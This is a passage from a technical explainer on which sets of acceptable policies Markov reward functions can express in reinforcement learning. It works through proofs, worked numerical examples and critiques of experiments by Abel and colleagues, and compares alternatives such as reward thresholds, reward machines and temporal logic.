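The published proof doesn't cover SOAPs, but a small change extends it to the equal criterion. The changed proof uses a different NP-hard problem, in which each clause must have exactly one true variable. Alice accepts every clause action and one reference action, which leads to the higher reference state with probability 1/3 and to the lower one otherwise. She rejects only the action that always leads to the lower state. For the rejected action to be worse, the lower state's reward must be 0 and the higher state's must be 1, so the accepted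 reference action has a value of 1/3. Every clause action must have the same value, so exactly one of its three variables must be true.

Both constructions need rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches. If Alice could reward the action itself, she would only need to give 1 for each accepted action and 0 for the rejected one.

Abel and colleagues call infinitely many outputs a strict requirement for efficient reward design. But if every policy visits every state and Alice uses the equal criterion, she needs only two reward values, the 0 and −1 used for product sets.

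### One reward function for several environments

So far, Alice has known the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose instead that she knows only that Bob will face one of several environments with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a reward function that realizes her task in all of these environments, if one exists (Proposition 4.6).

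Alice writes the constraints for each environment and puts them all into one linear program with the same unknown rewards. The fringe depends only on the states and actions, so she lists it once, but she must compute new visitation vectors for each environment. If the largest shared margin is positive, the rewards work in every environment.

The program can fail even when the task is expressible in each environment separately (Theorem 4.7). In an example from Abel and colleagues, with the states renamed, the agent starts on a porch and moves to a kitchen or a hall with equal probability, whatever it does. In environment X, action 1 then keeps the agent in its current room and action 2 moves it to the other room. In environment Y, these effects are swapped. Alice accepts policies that take action 1 in the kitchen, action 2 in the hall, and either action on the porch.

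In X, an agent with an acceptable policy stays in the kitchen and leaves the hall for the kitchen. Suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 in the kitchen, −1 in the hall and 0 on the porch. With γ = 0.9, the agent's value is 10 from the kitchen and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from the hall, so its start-state value is 0.9 × (10 + 8)/2 = 8.1. The start-state value is 0 for always staying put or always switching rooms, and −8.1 for heading for the hall and staying there. The rewards therefore realize her task.

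In Y, the same policies take the agent to the hall and keep it there. Staying in the hall must therefore be better than going back and forth between the rooms, so Alice has to give the hall the higher reward. In X, the kitchen needs the higher reward because leaving the hall for good must be better than staying in it, so no single choice of rewards works in both environments.

This argument assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If they can also depend on the action, Alice can give −1 for action 2 in the kitchen, −1 for action 1 in the hall, and 0 for everything else. Acceptable policies then have a value of 0 in both environments and all others have a negative value, so the conflict disappears.

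The same fix works for any product set. Suppose some reward function realizes the set in a given environment, but giving 0 for allowed actions and −1 for forbidden ones doesn't. Then some bad policy must have a value of 0, which means it takes only allowed actions in the states it visits. Replacing its forbidden actions in the states it never visits gives a good policy with the same visitation vector. No reward function could separate those two policies, which contradicts the assumption. This single reward function therefore realizes the product set in every environment where any reward function can.

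Abel and colleagues suspected that conflicts between environments also arise when rewards can depend on actions or on the next state. For policy orderings, they do. Suppose Alice knows that Bob is in the two-state example but not whether his discount factor is 0.9 or 0.5. She wants π12 and π21 to be equally good, and both better than π22. The difference between the two good policies is

V(π12) − V(π21) = (d₁ − γ d₂)/(1 − γ²),

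so a tie needs d₁ = 0.9 d₂ in one case and d₁ = 0.5 d₂ in the other. Alice can meet either requirement on its own. To meet both, she has to set d₁ and d₂ to 0, and then π22 ties as well. Letting rewards depend on the next state doesn't help, because the next state is always the same for a given current state.

What Alice needs to know about Bob's environment depends on her task. If the task is a product set, meaning a list of allowed actions, she can write down the rewards of 0 and −1 without knowing the transition probabilities. If it balances behaviour in one state against behaviour in another, as this ordering does, she must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. Abel and colleagues draw that lesson for tasks in general, which is too strong for product sets.

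For tasks that need such a balance, a reward found by the combined program is guaranteed to work only in the environments Alice included. If a floor makes a robot slip somewhere between 10% and 30% of the time, she can test 10%, 20% and 30%, but a reward that works at those values may fail at 25%. Abel and colleagues suggest letting Alice and Bob interact over several rounds, so that she can revise the rewards after seeing what he does with them.

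## Experiments on how many sets reward can express

The either-or task proves that some SOAPs have no reward function, but it doesn't show how often Alice will encounter such SOAPs. Abel and colleagues tried to measure this by running their algorithm on randomly chosen SOAPs. In a second experiment, they trained a learning agent on a reward function the algorithm had produced.

### Two hundred random sets per data point

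For each data point, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random SOAPs in a small environment and used the linear program to check each one under both criteria. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, which gives 81 policies. Its transition probabilities were random but fixed. They then varied six factors, one at a time:

- the number of actions
- the number of states, from two to six
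- the discount factor, from 0 to 1
- the number of good policies in the SOAP, from one to five
- the entropy of the transitions
- the spread of the SOAP

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next state is. For each state and action, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible next states. (The formula in the appendix leaves out the first p.) Entropy is 0 if the next state is certain and 2 bits if all four states are equally likely.

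Spread measures how much the good policies differ from one another. Abel and colleagues pick a random reference policy and build each further policy from it. In every state, the new policy takes a random action with a set probability and otherwise copies the reference policy. When that probability is low, the policies are nearly the same.

They present the results as six plots and describe the trends in words. The expressible fraction was below one in nearly all cases, and it was clearly higher under the range criterion than under the equal criterion. It fell as the SOAPs grew. It also fell as the good policies became more spread out, which they found the most striking trend. They warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used, though changing other settings mostly moved the curves up or down without changing their shape.

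### Checking the result by counting

The expressible fraction can be calculated exactly for SOAPs with two policies, the default size given in the appendix. If every policy visits every state, a reward function can express a SOAP under the equal criterion if and only if the SOAP is a product set. Two policies form a product set only if they differ in just one state.

With four states and three actions, each of the 81 policies has 8 neighbours that differ from it in one state. That makes 81 × 8 / 2 = 324 suitable pairs out of 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240, or 10%. In general the fraction is |S|(|A| − 1) / (|A|^|S| − 1), which falls quickly as the environment grows.

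| States | Actions | Two-policy SOAPs | Expressible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 351 | 81 | 23% |
| 4 | 2 | 120 | 32 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 3,240 | 324 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 32,640 | 1,536 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 265,356 | 4,374 | 1.6% |

If some policies never reach a state, the share can only be lower, because two good policies that differ in more than one state fail the link test in any environment.

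The formula does not include the discount factor or the transition probabilities, so for two-policy SOAPs the discount factor should make no difference as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1. At exactly 0, only the agent's first action counts, so the 81 policies fall into three groups of 27, with equal values within each group, and no reward function can single out two policies. Entropy should matter only near zero, where each action leads to one next state with certainty and some policies may never reach all four states. If a good policy misses a state, two other policies behave identically to it, and a two-policy SOAP cannot include all three.

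The effect of spread can be calculated as well. Let θ be the chance of heads. If the random action can be any of the three, the second policy differs from the reference policy in a given state with probability q = 2θ/3. The SOAP is expressible if the two policies differ in exactly one state, or in none, in which case it has only one member. The probability of this is

(1 − q)⁴ + 4q(1 − q)³,

which is 98% for θ = 0.1, 59% for θ = 0.5 and 11% for θ = 1. This agrees with the decline that Abel and colleagues report. They explain it by saying that more spread-out SOAPs are likely to force more bad policies to be optimal. Two policies that differ in all four states, for example, can both be optimal only if 14 other policies are optimal too.

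### The gap between the two criteria

The gap between the range and equal criteria is harder to explain, because for two-policy SOAPs the criteria coincide in every environment.

By the link test, any two-policy SOAP that meets the range criterion is a product set. If some reward function can express a product set, rewards of 0 and −1 realize it under the equal criterion, so they realize these two-policy SOAPs too.

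The criteria first give different results for sets of three policies. With four states and three actions, there are 85,320 such SOAPs, and 2,052 of them pass the link test. In 108 of these, the policies agree in three states and between them take all three actions in the fourth, so they form a product set. Each of the other 1,944 consists of a middle policy and two neighbours, one differing from it in one state and the other in another.

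These 1,944 fail the equal criterion, but all of them meet the range criterion if every policy visits every state. If b is the policy that makes both changes, Alice can give −1 for each of b's actions and 0 for the rest, which makes b the worst policy. She then adds a large penalty to every action that none of the three good policies takes. This doesn't change the value of b or the good policies, and it pushes all other policies below them. So 2.4% of three-policy SOAPs are expressible under the range criterion, compared with 0.13% under the equal criterion.

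The ratio is large, but the absolute difference is small. In a sample of 200 SOAPs, we would expect about five to be expressible under the range criterion and usually none under the equal criterion.

The appendix describes the set sizes in two ways. One sentence gives a default size of two, but a few lines later Abel and colleagues write that they draw a size at random between 1 and the number of policies, then draw SOAPs of that size. If they drew a new size for each SOAP, the expected fractions of expressible SOAPs would be about 2.6% under the equal criterion and 4% under the range criterion. If they drew one size for each data point, both fractions would be practically zero at most points, because almost no SOAPs are expressible at nearly any size between 1 and 81.

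Neither description accounts for a clear gap across the plots. If Abel and colleagues drew separate samples for the two criteria, chance could produce differences of several percentage points, but these wouldn't consistently favour the range criterion. Some plots may also have used SOAPs with more than two policies. According to the appendix, a coin weight near one gives a SOAP with "many different policies", which suggests more than two. The published details aren't enough to determine what caused the gap.

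*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2022) repeats the plots for set size, entropy and spread and again reports the gap. It restates the same experiment, and there seems to be no independent replication.

### The fraction depends on how the sets are drawn

Even without this discrepancy, no single number tells us what fraction of SOAPs reward can express. The same environment gives very different answers depending on how someone draws the SOAPs. For four states and three actions, with every policy visiting every state, the fractions are:

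| How the SOAP is drawn | Equal criterion | Range criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 100% | 100% |
| Two policies | 10% | 10% |
| Three policies | 0.13% | 2.4% |
| All policies but one | 0% | 100% |
| Random size from 1 to 81, then a random set of that size | 2.6% | about 4% |
| Any non-empty set, all equally likely | 1 in 10²¹ | less than 1 in 10¹³ |

If 200 SOAPs were drawn as in the last row, almost certainly none would be expressible, whereas all of them would be if each contained only a single policy.

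The fraction of tasks that reward can express also depends on whether Alice must classify every policy. Suppose she names two good policies and one bad one and leaves the rest unclassified, as Miura allows. If every policy visits every state, a scalar reward function with a threshold can always separate the good policies from the bad one. She can give −1 for each of the bad policy's actions and 0 for everything else. The fraction rises from 10% to 100% only because she no longer has to reject the other 78 policies.

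Abel and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just "manufactured corner cases". The experiment shows that such tasks are common among random SOAPs, but random SOAPs are themselves artificial. With four states and three actions, two random policies differ in 2.7 states on average, and there is usually no reason to accept those two and reject the other 79.

The SOAPs that people want tend to have a pattern, which can make them easier or harder to express. *On Tasks and Rewards* gives the example "Reach the goal in under ten steps in expectation". This task may accept thousands of policies, and a random SOAP of that size would have practically no chance of being expressible. Yet a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal expresses the task under the range criterion if the discount factor is close enough to 1, because each policy's value is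 then close to minus its expected number of steps. By contrast, no reward function expresses the task of circling a block clockwise or counterclockwise, which Abel and colleagues describe, even though it accepts only two policies and has an obvious purpose.

Estimating how often designers will meet a task that reward can't express would require collecting and testing tasks that designers actually set, rather than using the random SOAPs.

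### Learning from a designed reward

The second experiment tests whether an agent can learn from a reward function built from a SOAP. Abel and colleagues used Russell and Norvig's grid with the flag and the fire. The grid has four columns, three rows and one wall, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner. Each move succeeds with probability 0.65. Otherwise the agent slips to one side or the other, with probability 0.175 each.

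The experiment compared two reward functions. The usual one gives +1 for entering the flag cell and −1 for entering the fire. The other came from running the paper's algorithm on a SOAP with two policies, both very cautious near the fire. In the textbook's layout, one cell has the fire on its right and the wall on its left. An agent that moves up from there has a 17.5% chance of slipping into the fire. If it pushes left against the wall instead, it can't enter the fire, but it has a 17.5% chance of slipping up and the same chance of slipping back down, so the safe action is slow.

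The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent updates this estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, set to 0.1. With probability 0.2 the agent explored by choosing an action at random, and otherwise it took the action with the highest estimate. Each run had 250 episodes of at most 10 steps. Abel and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times with each reward function.

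After every episode, they scored how closely the agent's greedy policy matched the nearer of the two good policies, with 1 meaning an exact match in every state the greedy policy reached.

The agent quickly learned one of the two good policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and its score levelled off slightly below 1.

This doesn't show that the designed reward is better, because the score measures agreement with the two policies that the designed reward was built to make optimal. The usual reward makes somewhat different policies optimal, so an agent that learned it perfectly could still score below 1. If Abel and colleagues had measured agreement with the optimal policies of the usual reward, the agent with the designed reward would probably have scored lower. They acknowledge in their appendix that neither kind of policy is necessarily better and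 that the two rewards "just convey different kinds of objectives".

The difference in speed is also hard to interpret. Abel and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the knowledge in the SOAP. Alice has already worked out a good action for every cell, and the algorithm turns her choices into rewards. With the usual reward, the agent must learn those actions from occasional visits to the flag and the fire. A fairer test of speed would add potential-based shaping to the usual reward, so that both agents get frequent feedback. Counting how often each agent reaches the flag and enters the fire would help compare the policies themselves, but Abel and colleagues don't report either number.

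## Specifications that recover the missing sets

A reward function gives each policy one start-state value, the sum of separate contributions from each state, so it cannot express the either-or task {π12, π21}. Alice can express the task if she scores each policy with more than one number or lets the reward in one state depend on what Bob did in another. Either change makes part of the problem harder, usually Bob's search for a good policy.

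### Several rewards with thresholds

Miura lets Alice specify several reward functions and, for each one, a minimum value that a policy must reach from the start state. Bob can then choose any policy that meets every minimum, instead of maximizing reward.

Two rewards are enough to specify the either-or task. Action 1 earns 0 under both. Action 2 earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, whichever state Bob is in. The threshold is 2 for the first reward and −8 for the second.

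| Policy | First value (at least 2) | Second value (at least −8) | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 0 | 0 | No |
| π12 | 4.737 | −4.737 | Yes |
| π21 | 5.263 | −5.263 | Yes |
| π22 | 10 | −10 | No |

The first value is the discounted number of times Bob takes action 2, and the second is its negative. Together the thresholds require this number to be between 2 and 8, out of a possible 10, which excludes π11 for taking action 2 too rarely and π22 for taking it too often.

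Miura's Proposition 1 shows that some collection of rewards and thresholds separates the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no bad policy's visitation vector is a weighted average of the good policies' vectors. The number of rewards needed is never more than the number of bad policies. Using a single reward requires the stricter condition that the convex hull of the good policies' vectors does not intersect the convex hull of the bad policies' vectors.

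Deterministic policies meet this condition if no good policy has the same visitation vector as a bad one (Corollary 1). To see why, suppose a bad policy's vector were an average of good policies' vectors. The bad policy takes only one action in each state it visits, so its vector is zero for every other action there. Visits can't be negative, so every good policy in the average must have the same zeros. Each of these good policies therefore behaves like the bad policy from the start onward and has the same vector, which contradicts the assumption.

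Alice can write suitable rewards directly by adding, for each bad policy, a reward function that gives −1 for each of that policy's actions and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the bad policy has a value of −10 and every policy that behaves differently has a higher value, so a threshold just above −10 excludes only the bad policy. This recovers both diagonals, which completes the 15 SOAPs of the two-state example. The method still can't separate policies that behave identically.

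### How many rewards Alice needs

One reward per bad policy is often far more than necessary. If Alice accepts only π22, a single reward rejects the other three policies.

Some tasks do need a separate reward function for each bad policy. Suppose the robot with the lamp patrols ten rooms in a fixed order, and Alice accepts a policy if it shines the lamp brightly in an even number of rooms. Then 512 of the 1,024 policies are bad. By the link test, any two policies that one threshold rejects must be linked by a chain of rejected policies, each differing from the next in one room. But changing one room in a bad policy makes the count even, so no two bad policies are one change apart. Each threshold can therefore reject only one bad policy, and Alice needs 512 reward functions.

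Miura leaves algorithms and their complexity to later work. Finding a deterministic policy that passes can be NP-hard even with two thresholds. Suppose action 1 in each room adds a fixed whole number to the policy's value, and Alice sets the thresholds so that the value must equal a target exactly. Finding a passing policy then means choosing a subset of these numbers that adds up to the target, which is the subset-sum problem.

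If Bob may choose actions at random, his problem becomes easy. The visitation vectors of stochastic policies satisfy a system of linear equations, and each threshold is a linear inequality, so a linear program finds a passing policy whenever one exists.

### Policies that toss a coin

The policy Bob finds that way may not be one Alice wants. If he tosses a fair coin in both states, he takes action 2 for 5 of the 10 discounted steps, so his values are 5 and −5 and he passes both thresholds. He also passes with any other probability of taking action 2 between 20% and 80%, as long as it is the same in both states. None of these policies reliably uses each action in exactly one state.

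Tighter thresholds can't exclude the fair coin while keeping both π12 and π21. Its visitation vector is the average of theirs, so it passes every threshold that both of them pass. If Alice lists the fair coin as bad, Proposition 1 shows that no number of rewards will separate it from the good policies.

An even worse policy also passes, in which Bob tosses a coin once at the start and then follows π11 or π22 forever. Thresholds on expected values restrict only the average over runs, and on average he takes action 2 for 5 discounted steps, even though every run is of a kind that Alice rejects.

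This doesn't matter if Bob can only adopt deterministic policies, because the thresholds then express Alice's SOAP exactly. But if his learning method adjusts action probabilities, he may settle on the coin toss and have no reason to change.

### Adding the last action to the state

"Always move in the same direction" fails on a slippery grid because Bob's cell doesn't show which direction he has been choosing. Alice can fix this by expanding each state to include both the cell and the direction Bob chose on the previous step, whichever way he slid. She then gives a reward of 0 for any first move, 0 for choosing the same direction again, and −1 for choosing a different one. This reward function is Markov in the enlarged environment. Bob earns a total of 0 if he never changes direction and less otherwise.

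The reward works because the task has become a product set. In the old environment, Alice could not say whether moving right in a given cell was allowed, but in the new one each state records a direction, and that direction is the allowed action.

But she is now choosing from a different set of policies. A 3 × 3 grid has 9 states and 262,144 policies. The enlarged version has 37 states, one for each combination of cell and previous move, plus the start, and about 1.9 × 10²² policies. Most of them behave in ways that no policy in the old environment could, such as moving right in a cell after a right move and up in the same cell after an up move.

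Adding the last action to the state gives the two-state example five states and 32 policies. Alice gives a reward of 1 when Bob's action differs from his previous one and 0 otherwise. π12 and π21 then earn 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9, while π11 and π22 earn 0. A new policy repeats the actions 1, 1, 2, 2, so it changes action on every other step and earns 4.263. Alice's original SOAP doesn't cover this policy, because the policy takes different actions on different visits to the same original state, so she has to reconsider which policies are acceptable. Strictly, the new reward realizes a new SOAP in a new environment.

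Alice can avoid this by putting the memory only in the reward. If Bob chooses his action from the original state alone, there are still four deterministic policies, with values of 9, 9, 0 and 0, and the reward realizes the original SOAP under the equal criterion. The problem is learning, because the reward for taking action 2 in the second state is now 1 or 0 depending on what Bob did in the first, and Q-learning keeps only one estimate for that state and action.

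Either way, adding memory rules out the coin toss. On average, half of a fair coin's actions differ from the previous one, so it earns 4.5, well below the good policies.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

Adding the whole history to the state is impractical because there are too many possible histories. A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, tracks only the part of the history that the task requires. It is a small finite-state automaton that moves between internal states as events occur in the environment and issues a reward for each move.

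For the robot that must shine its lamp brightly in an even number of rooms, a machine with two internal states is enough, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". The machine switches states after each bright room. After the tenth room, it gives a reward of 1 if the count is even and starts again. A policy on Alice's list has a value of 0.595, and any other deterministic policy has a value of 0. The same task needed 512 reward functions with thresholds.

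Bob usually learns in the product of the environment and the machine, where each state pairs an environment state with a machine state. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues note in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) that any reinforcement learning algorithm for ordinary environments also works in the product, because each sample includes the machine's state. The drawbacks are a larger state space and the change in the set of policies described above.

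Temporal logic lets Alice write a condition on whole runs, using operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". Subramani and colleagues score a policy by the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Their formula for the either-or task is that action 1 implies action 2 next, and action 2 implies action 1 next. As printed, without "always" in front, it tests only the first two steps. This separates the four deterministic policies, but a fair-coin policy still satisfies the formula half the time. Adding "always" in front reduces that probability to 0.

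The formula with "always" also gives nearly every other policy a value of 0. If Bob follows π12 but takes the wrong action on 1% of steps, he will eventually break the pattern and get 0, the same as π11. The reward machine that rewards each change of action gives him 8.82 out of 9. Subramani and colleagues prove that a slight change in policy changes a reward machine's values only slightly, whereas temporal logic allows sudden jumps. The jumps let Alice express absolute requirements, but Bob can't tell from the formula's value how close he is to meeting them.

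Alice can turn any list of good policies into a formula by writing "always follow the first, or always follow the second", and so on. Every good policy satisfies this formula with probability 1. The formula expresses her SOAP if each bad policy has some chance of producing a run that no good policy could produce. When each move has only one possible outcome, this condition holds for every SOAP whose good and bad policies behave differently.

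Formulas and machines can also be too strict. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of an agent in a game similar to Minecraft that has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. Earlier methods derived a reward machine from one plan, so a machine built from the iron plan gives no reward for a rope bridge. Suppose the rope bridge takes 8 steps from the agent's current position and the iron bridge takes 15. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on completion is worth 0.43 after 8 steps but only 0.21 after 15. The agent still learns the slower route because the machine rewards only the iron bridge.

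Varricchione and colleagues' maximally permissive reward machine accepts every plan that achieves the goal, in every workable order. Here there are two such plans, and each lets the agent collect its two materials in either order. The researchers prove that the best policies under this machine earn at least as much reward as the best policies under a machine built from any single plan. If the planner's description of the environment captures everything relevant to the goal, the best policies under the permissive machine also match the best policies for the original task. In three tasks in the game, agents trained with this machine earned more reward than agents trained with single-plan machines. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of planning actions, though the researchers expect it to be small in practice.

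Some goals require the agent to remember a running total. Skalse and Abate consider a designer who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. In expected utility theory, she could apply a curved function to the totals so that large ones count for proportionally less. Skalse and Abate prove that a second Markov reward function can't do this for all possible runs when γ is at least 0.5, because if it ranks the runs in the same order as the first, its totals must be a positive multiple of the first one's plus a constant. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that lets the agent use the accumulated total when it decides. Alice can then ask Bob to keep the total of each run within a range, whereas Miura's thresholds constrain only the average.

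### When no run shows the whole pattern

Memory can't express every SOAP that thresholds can. Suppose a robot starts on a porch, enters the kitchen or the hall with equal probability, and stays there forever. Alice accepts a policy if it would take action 1 in exactly one of the two rooms, and she doesn't care what it does on the porch.

No run ever includes both rooms. If Bob takes action 1 in the kitchen, he may be following a good policy that takes action 2 in the hall or a bad one that takes action 1 there too. A reward based on the run's history, however long, therefore contributes one amount for the kitchen and a separate amount for the hall. For any fixed choice on the porch, the values of the two good policies again add up to the same total as the values of the two bad ones, so Alice's task fails for the same reason as before.

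Miura's thresholds of 2 and −8 still work if actions on the porch earn no reward. Each room gets 4.5 discounted visits on average, so the discounted uses of action 2 in the rooms total 0, 4.5, 4.5 and 9 for the four combinations. The thresholds accept the two good combinations, which total 4.5 each, and reject the other two.

This is possible because the thresholds apply to expected values, which combine runs that end in different rooms. Bob can't tell from a single run whether he has passed, so he must estimate his expected values over many runs or calculate them from a model of the house.

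### Rules for combining several rewards

Thresholds are one of many ways to combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate study when a single reward function can rank all policies, including stochastic ones, in the same order as such a combination. They prove in Theorem 1 that this is possible only if a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards gives that order.

In the main step of the proof, two policies have the same value under each of the original rewards. Any rule that uses only those values must rank the two policies equally, and so must the single reward that replaces the rule. The single reward's value is also linear in the visitation vector, and a linear function that is constant whenever several others are constant must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

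In the two-state example, let one reward give 1 for action 1 and the other give 1 for action 2, so that each policy has two values. A rule that Skalse and Abate call MaxMin ranks policies by the smaller of the two. Their MaxSat rule counts the thresholds a policy meets. Requiring a value of at least 2 under each reward is the same condition as Miura's.

| Policy | Value for action 1 | Value for action 2 | Smaller value | Thresholds met |
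|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π12 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 4.737 | 2 |
| π21 | 4.737 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 2 |
| π22 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Both rules express the either-or task among deterministic policies. A weighted sum cannot express it, because the sum would itself be a single Markov reward. Unlike the thresholds, MaxMin ranks the coin toss above both good policies. Letting Bob randomize therefore raises the best achievable value under MaxMin, which never happens with a single reward function.

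Skalse and Abate suggest that the best policy under such rules may have to depend on what the agent has earned so far. For MaxMin that is true only if Bob can't randomize. The two values always add up to 10, so the smaller one can't exceed 5, and Bob can reach 5 by flipping a fair coin, which requires no memory.

They also sketch how an agent could learn under these rules. If the combined score is a smooth function of the separate values, the agent can estimate how the score changes with its policy and adjust the policy to raise the score. This applies to a softened version of MaxMin but not to counting thresholds, because a small change in the policy usually leaves the count unchanged.

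A lexicographic rule puts the rewards in order of priority and uses the second only to break ties in the first. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward reproduces such an ordering unless all the rewards after the first non-constant one are redundant. But for SOAPs, the rule expresses no set that a single reward cannot. Suppose Alice cares first about action 1 in the second state, and then about action 1 in the first. The lexicographic order is π11, π21, π12, π22. A reward of 2 for action 1 in the second state and 1 in the first gives these policies values of 14.737, 9.474, 5.263 and 0, so it ranks them in the same order. An environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between different values of the first reward, and a large enough weight on that reward always outweighs the second. The values of stochastic policies under the first reward can differ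 by arbitrarily little, so no weight is large enough for them.

### Being able to return to the start

Skalse and Abate also study what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to the start state. An agent that never returns can still satisfy this instruction, as long as it always remains able to return.

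They formalize this with a modal reward function, which depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. For example, it could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot return to the start. They prove in Theorem 3 that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks the policies in the same way as the modal one. No single ordinary reward function does so in every environment, unless the dependence on the transitions makes no real difference.

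Suppose Alice accepts every policy that preserves the way back. In one house, the cellar door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind whoever enters. In the second house, she can give a reward of −1 for entering the cellar and 0 for everything else, which makes every acceptable policy optimal. In the first house, the same reward would rule out entering the cellar, even though doing so is harmless there. Her SOAP is expressible in each house, so modal tasks aren't among the missing sets, but she lacks a single reward function that works in both.

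Here the list of allowed actions depends on the doors, unlike in "take only these actions", where the list stays the same and so rewards of 0 and −1 carry over from one environment to another.

Skalse and Abate argue that writing a separate reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, since Alice would have to examine every state in advance. This objection is weak if she already knows the transitions, because a simple search finds all the states with no way back. It is stronger when nobody knows the transitions beforehand, but then a modal reward only moves the work to Bob. He has to learn which doors lock before he can calculate his own reward, and he may learn this by getting locked in.

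They think this helps most when an agent trains in a simulation and then works in the real world. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one leaves a margin for error if the simulation underestimates the risk.

### Comparing seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, including most of those above. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. They determine whether the first formalism can express the second for each of the 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself.

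The either-or task provides one of their separations. They use the two-state environment with a random start and require π12 and π21 to tie, π11 and π22 to tie, and the first pair to rank higher. A Markov reward can't do this. Neither can a regularized reward, which adds a bonus or penalty that depends on the action probabilities in the current state. For a deterministic policy, that bonus is just one more reward attached to an action. (It does solve the earlier rock, paper and scissors task, since a bonus for unpredictability makes the equal mixture the only optimal policy.)

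Reward machines and temporal logic can express the ordering, as described above. A single Markov reward can too, if Alice applies a nonlinear function, such as the absolute value, to its expected total. In the version with a fixed start, she gives 1 for each action that π12 takes and −1 for each action that π21 takes. The expected totals are 10 for π12, −10 for π21, 0.526 for π11 and −0.526 for π22, so the absolute value is 10 for the two good policies and 0.526 for the two bad ones. With the random start that Subramani and colleagues use, both bad policies get 0. The fair coin also gets 0, so this method excludes it, which no number of thresholds could do.

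The comparison uses policy orderings, so some of its separations disappear for SOAPs. In an environment with one state and three actions, Markov rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank the three deterministic policies. A temporal logic formula can't rank all three, because it is either true or false of each policy's only run, which gives just two levels. A SOAP needs only two levels, so this limit doesn't affect Alice. Subramani and colleagues chose orderings because they reveal every difference that SOAPs would reveal and more. That is reasonable for a general comparison, but it makes the results too pessimistic for someone who only wants to separate good policies from bad.

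The results also depend on which policies Bob can use. Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that choose each action based on the current state, possibly at random. With this restriction, an objective that may rank visitation vectors in any way can express everything a reward machine can. They point out that this no longer holds if policies can depend on history. Suppose Bob tosses one coin at the start and then follows π12 or π21 forever. His policy has the same visitation vector as one that tosses a coin at every step, so no objective based only on visitation vectors can distinguish the two. The machine that rewards each change of action gives Bob's policy 9 and the other 4.5.

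The formalisms near the top of their map are hard to use. One applies an arbitrary function to the expected totals of several rewards. To reach its full expressive power, it needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 324 functions for a grid of nine cells with four actions. Another applies an arbitrary function to the total reward of each run, and the proof of its expressive power encodes the entire run in the digits of that total, which a computer can't store. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimize in general, but they didn't test this.

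### Expressive power against ease of computation

Abel and Ho compare goal languages on the two considerations in a table. For computation, they mostly ask whether a language supports dynamic programming, which computes the best value of each state from the best values of the states that follow it. If it does, Bob can find an optimal policy without comparing every pair of policies.

| Goal language | Supports dynamic programming | Expressive power compared with Markov reward |
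|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Yes | Same |
| First-order logic | Yes | Same |
| Average reward | Yes | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive | Yes | Greater |
| Constrained | Yes | Greater |
| Lexicographic | No | Greater |
| Satisficing | Unknown | Greater |
| Temporal logic | Yes | Greater, including goals about time |
| Reward programs | Varies | Greater, including goals about time |

Reward programs, from 2025 work by Davidson and colleagues, are code that produces rewards, so how easily Bob can plan with one depends on what the code does.

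A language with "greater" expressivity than Markov reward may still be unable to express some tasks that Markov reward can. Subramani and colleagues describe two paths that lead into the same endless loop. A Markov reward of 1 on the upper path makes that path better. Average reward, which scores a policy by its long-run reward per step, gives both paths the same score because the first few steps don't affect the long-run average. Average reward therefore can't express a SOAP that accepts only the upper path, although Markov reward can.

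A "yes" for dynamic programming also needs qualifying. For temporal logic, Bob has to use it on the product of the environment and an automaton, which may have many more states than the environment. For constrained goals, the best policy may need to randomize. Suppose Alice wants as many discounted uses of action 1 as possible, with at least 3 discounted uses of action 2. The best deterministic policy is π12, with 5.263 uses of action 1. A policy that takes action 2 with probability 0.3 in both states gets 7, but a method that picks one best action in each state would not find it.

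Abel and Ho also answer "no" for lexicographic goals, citing a 2025 paper by Shakerinava and colleagues, but that answer can't apply to every such goal either. With two rewards in a finite environment, Bob can run dynamic programming on the first reward, discard every action that loses value, and then run it again on the second reward, using only the remaining actions.

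## Does the result refute the reward hypothesis?

Sutton stated the reward hypothesis without mentioning policies, start states or Markov reward functions. Inexpressible SOAPs therefore count against it only with the help of further premises. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A set of acceptable policies can be a goal.
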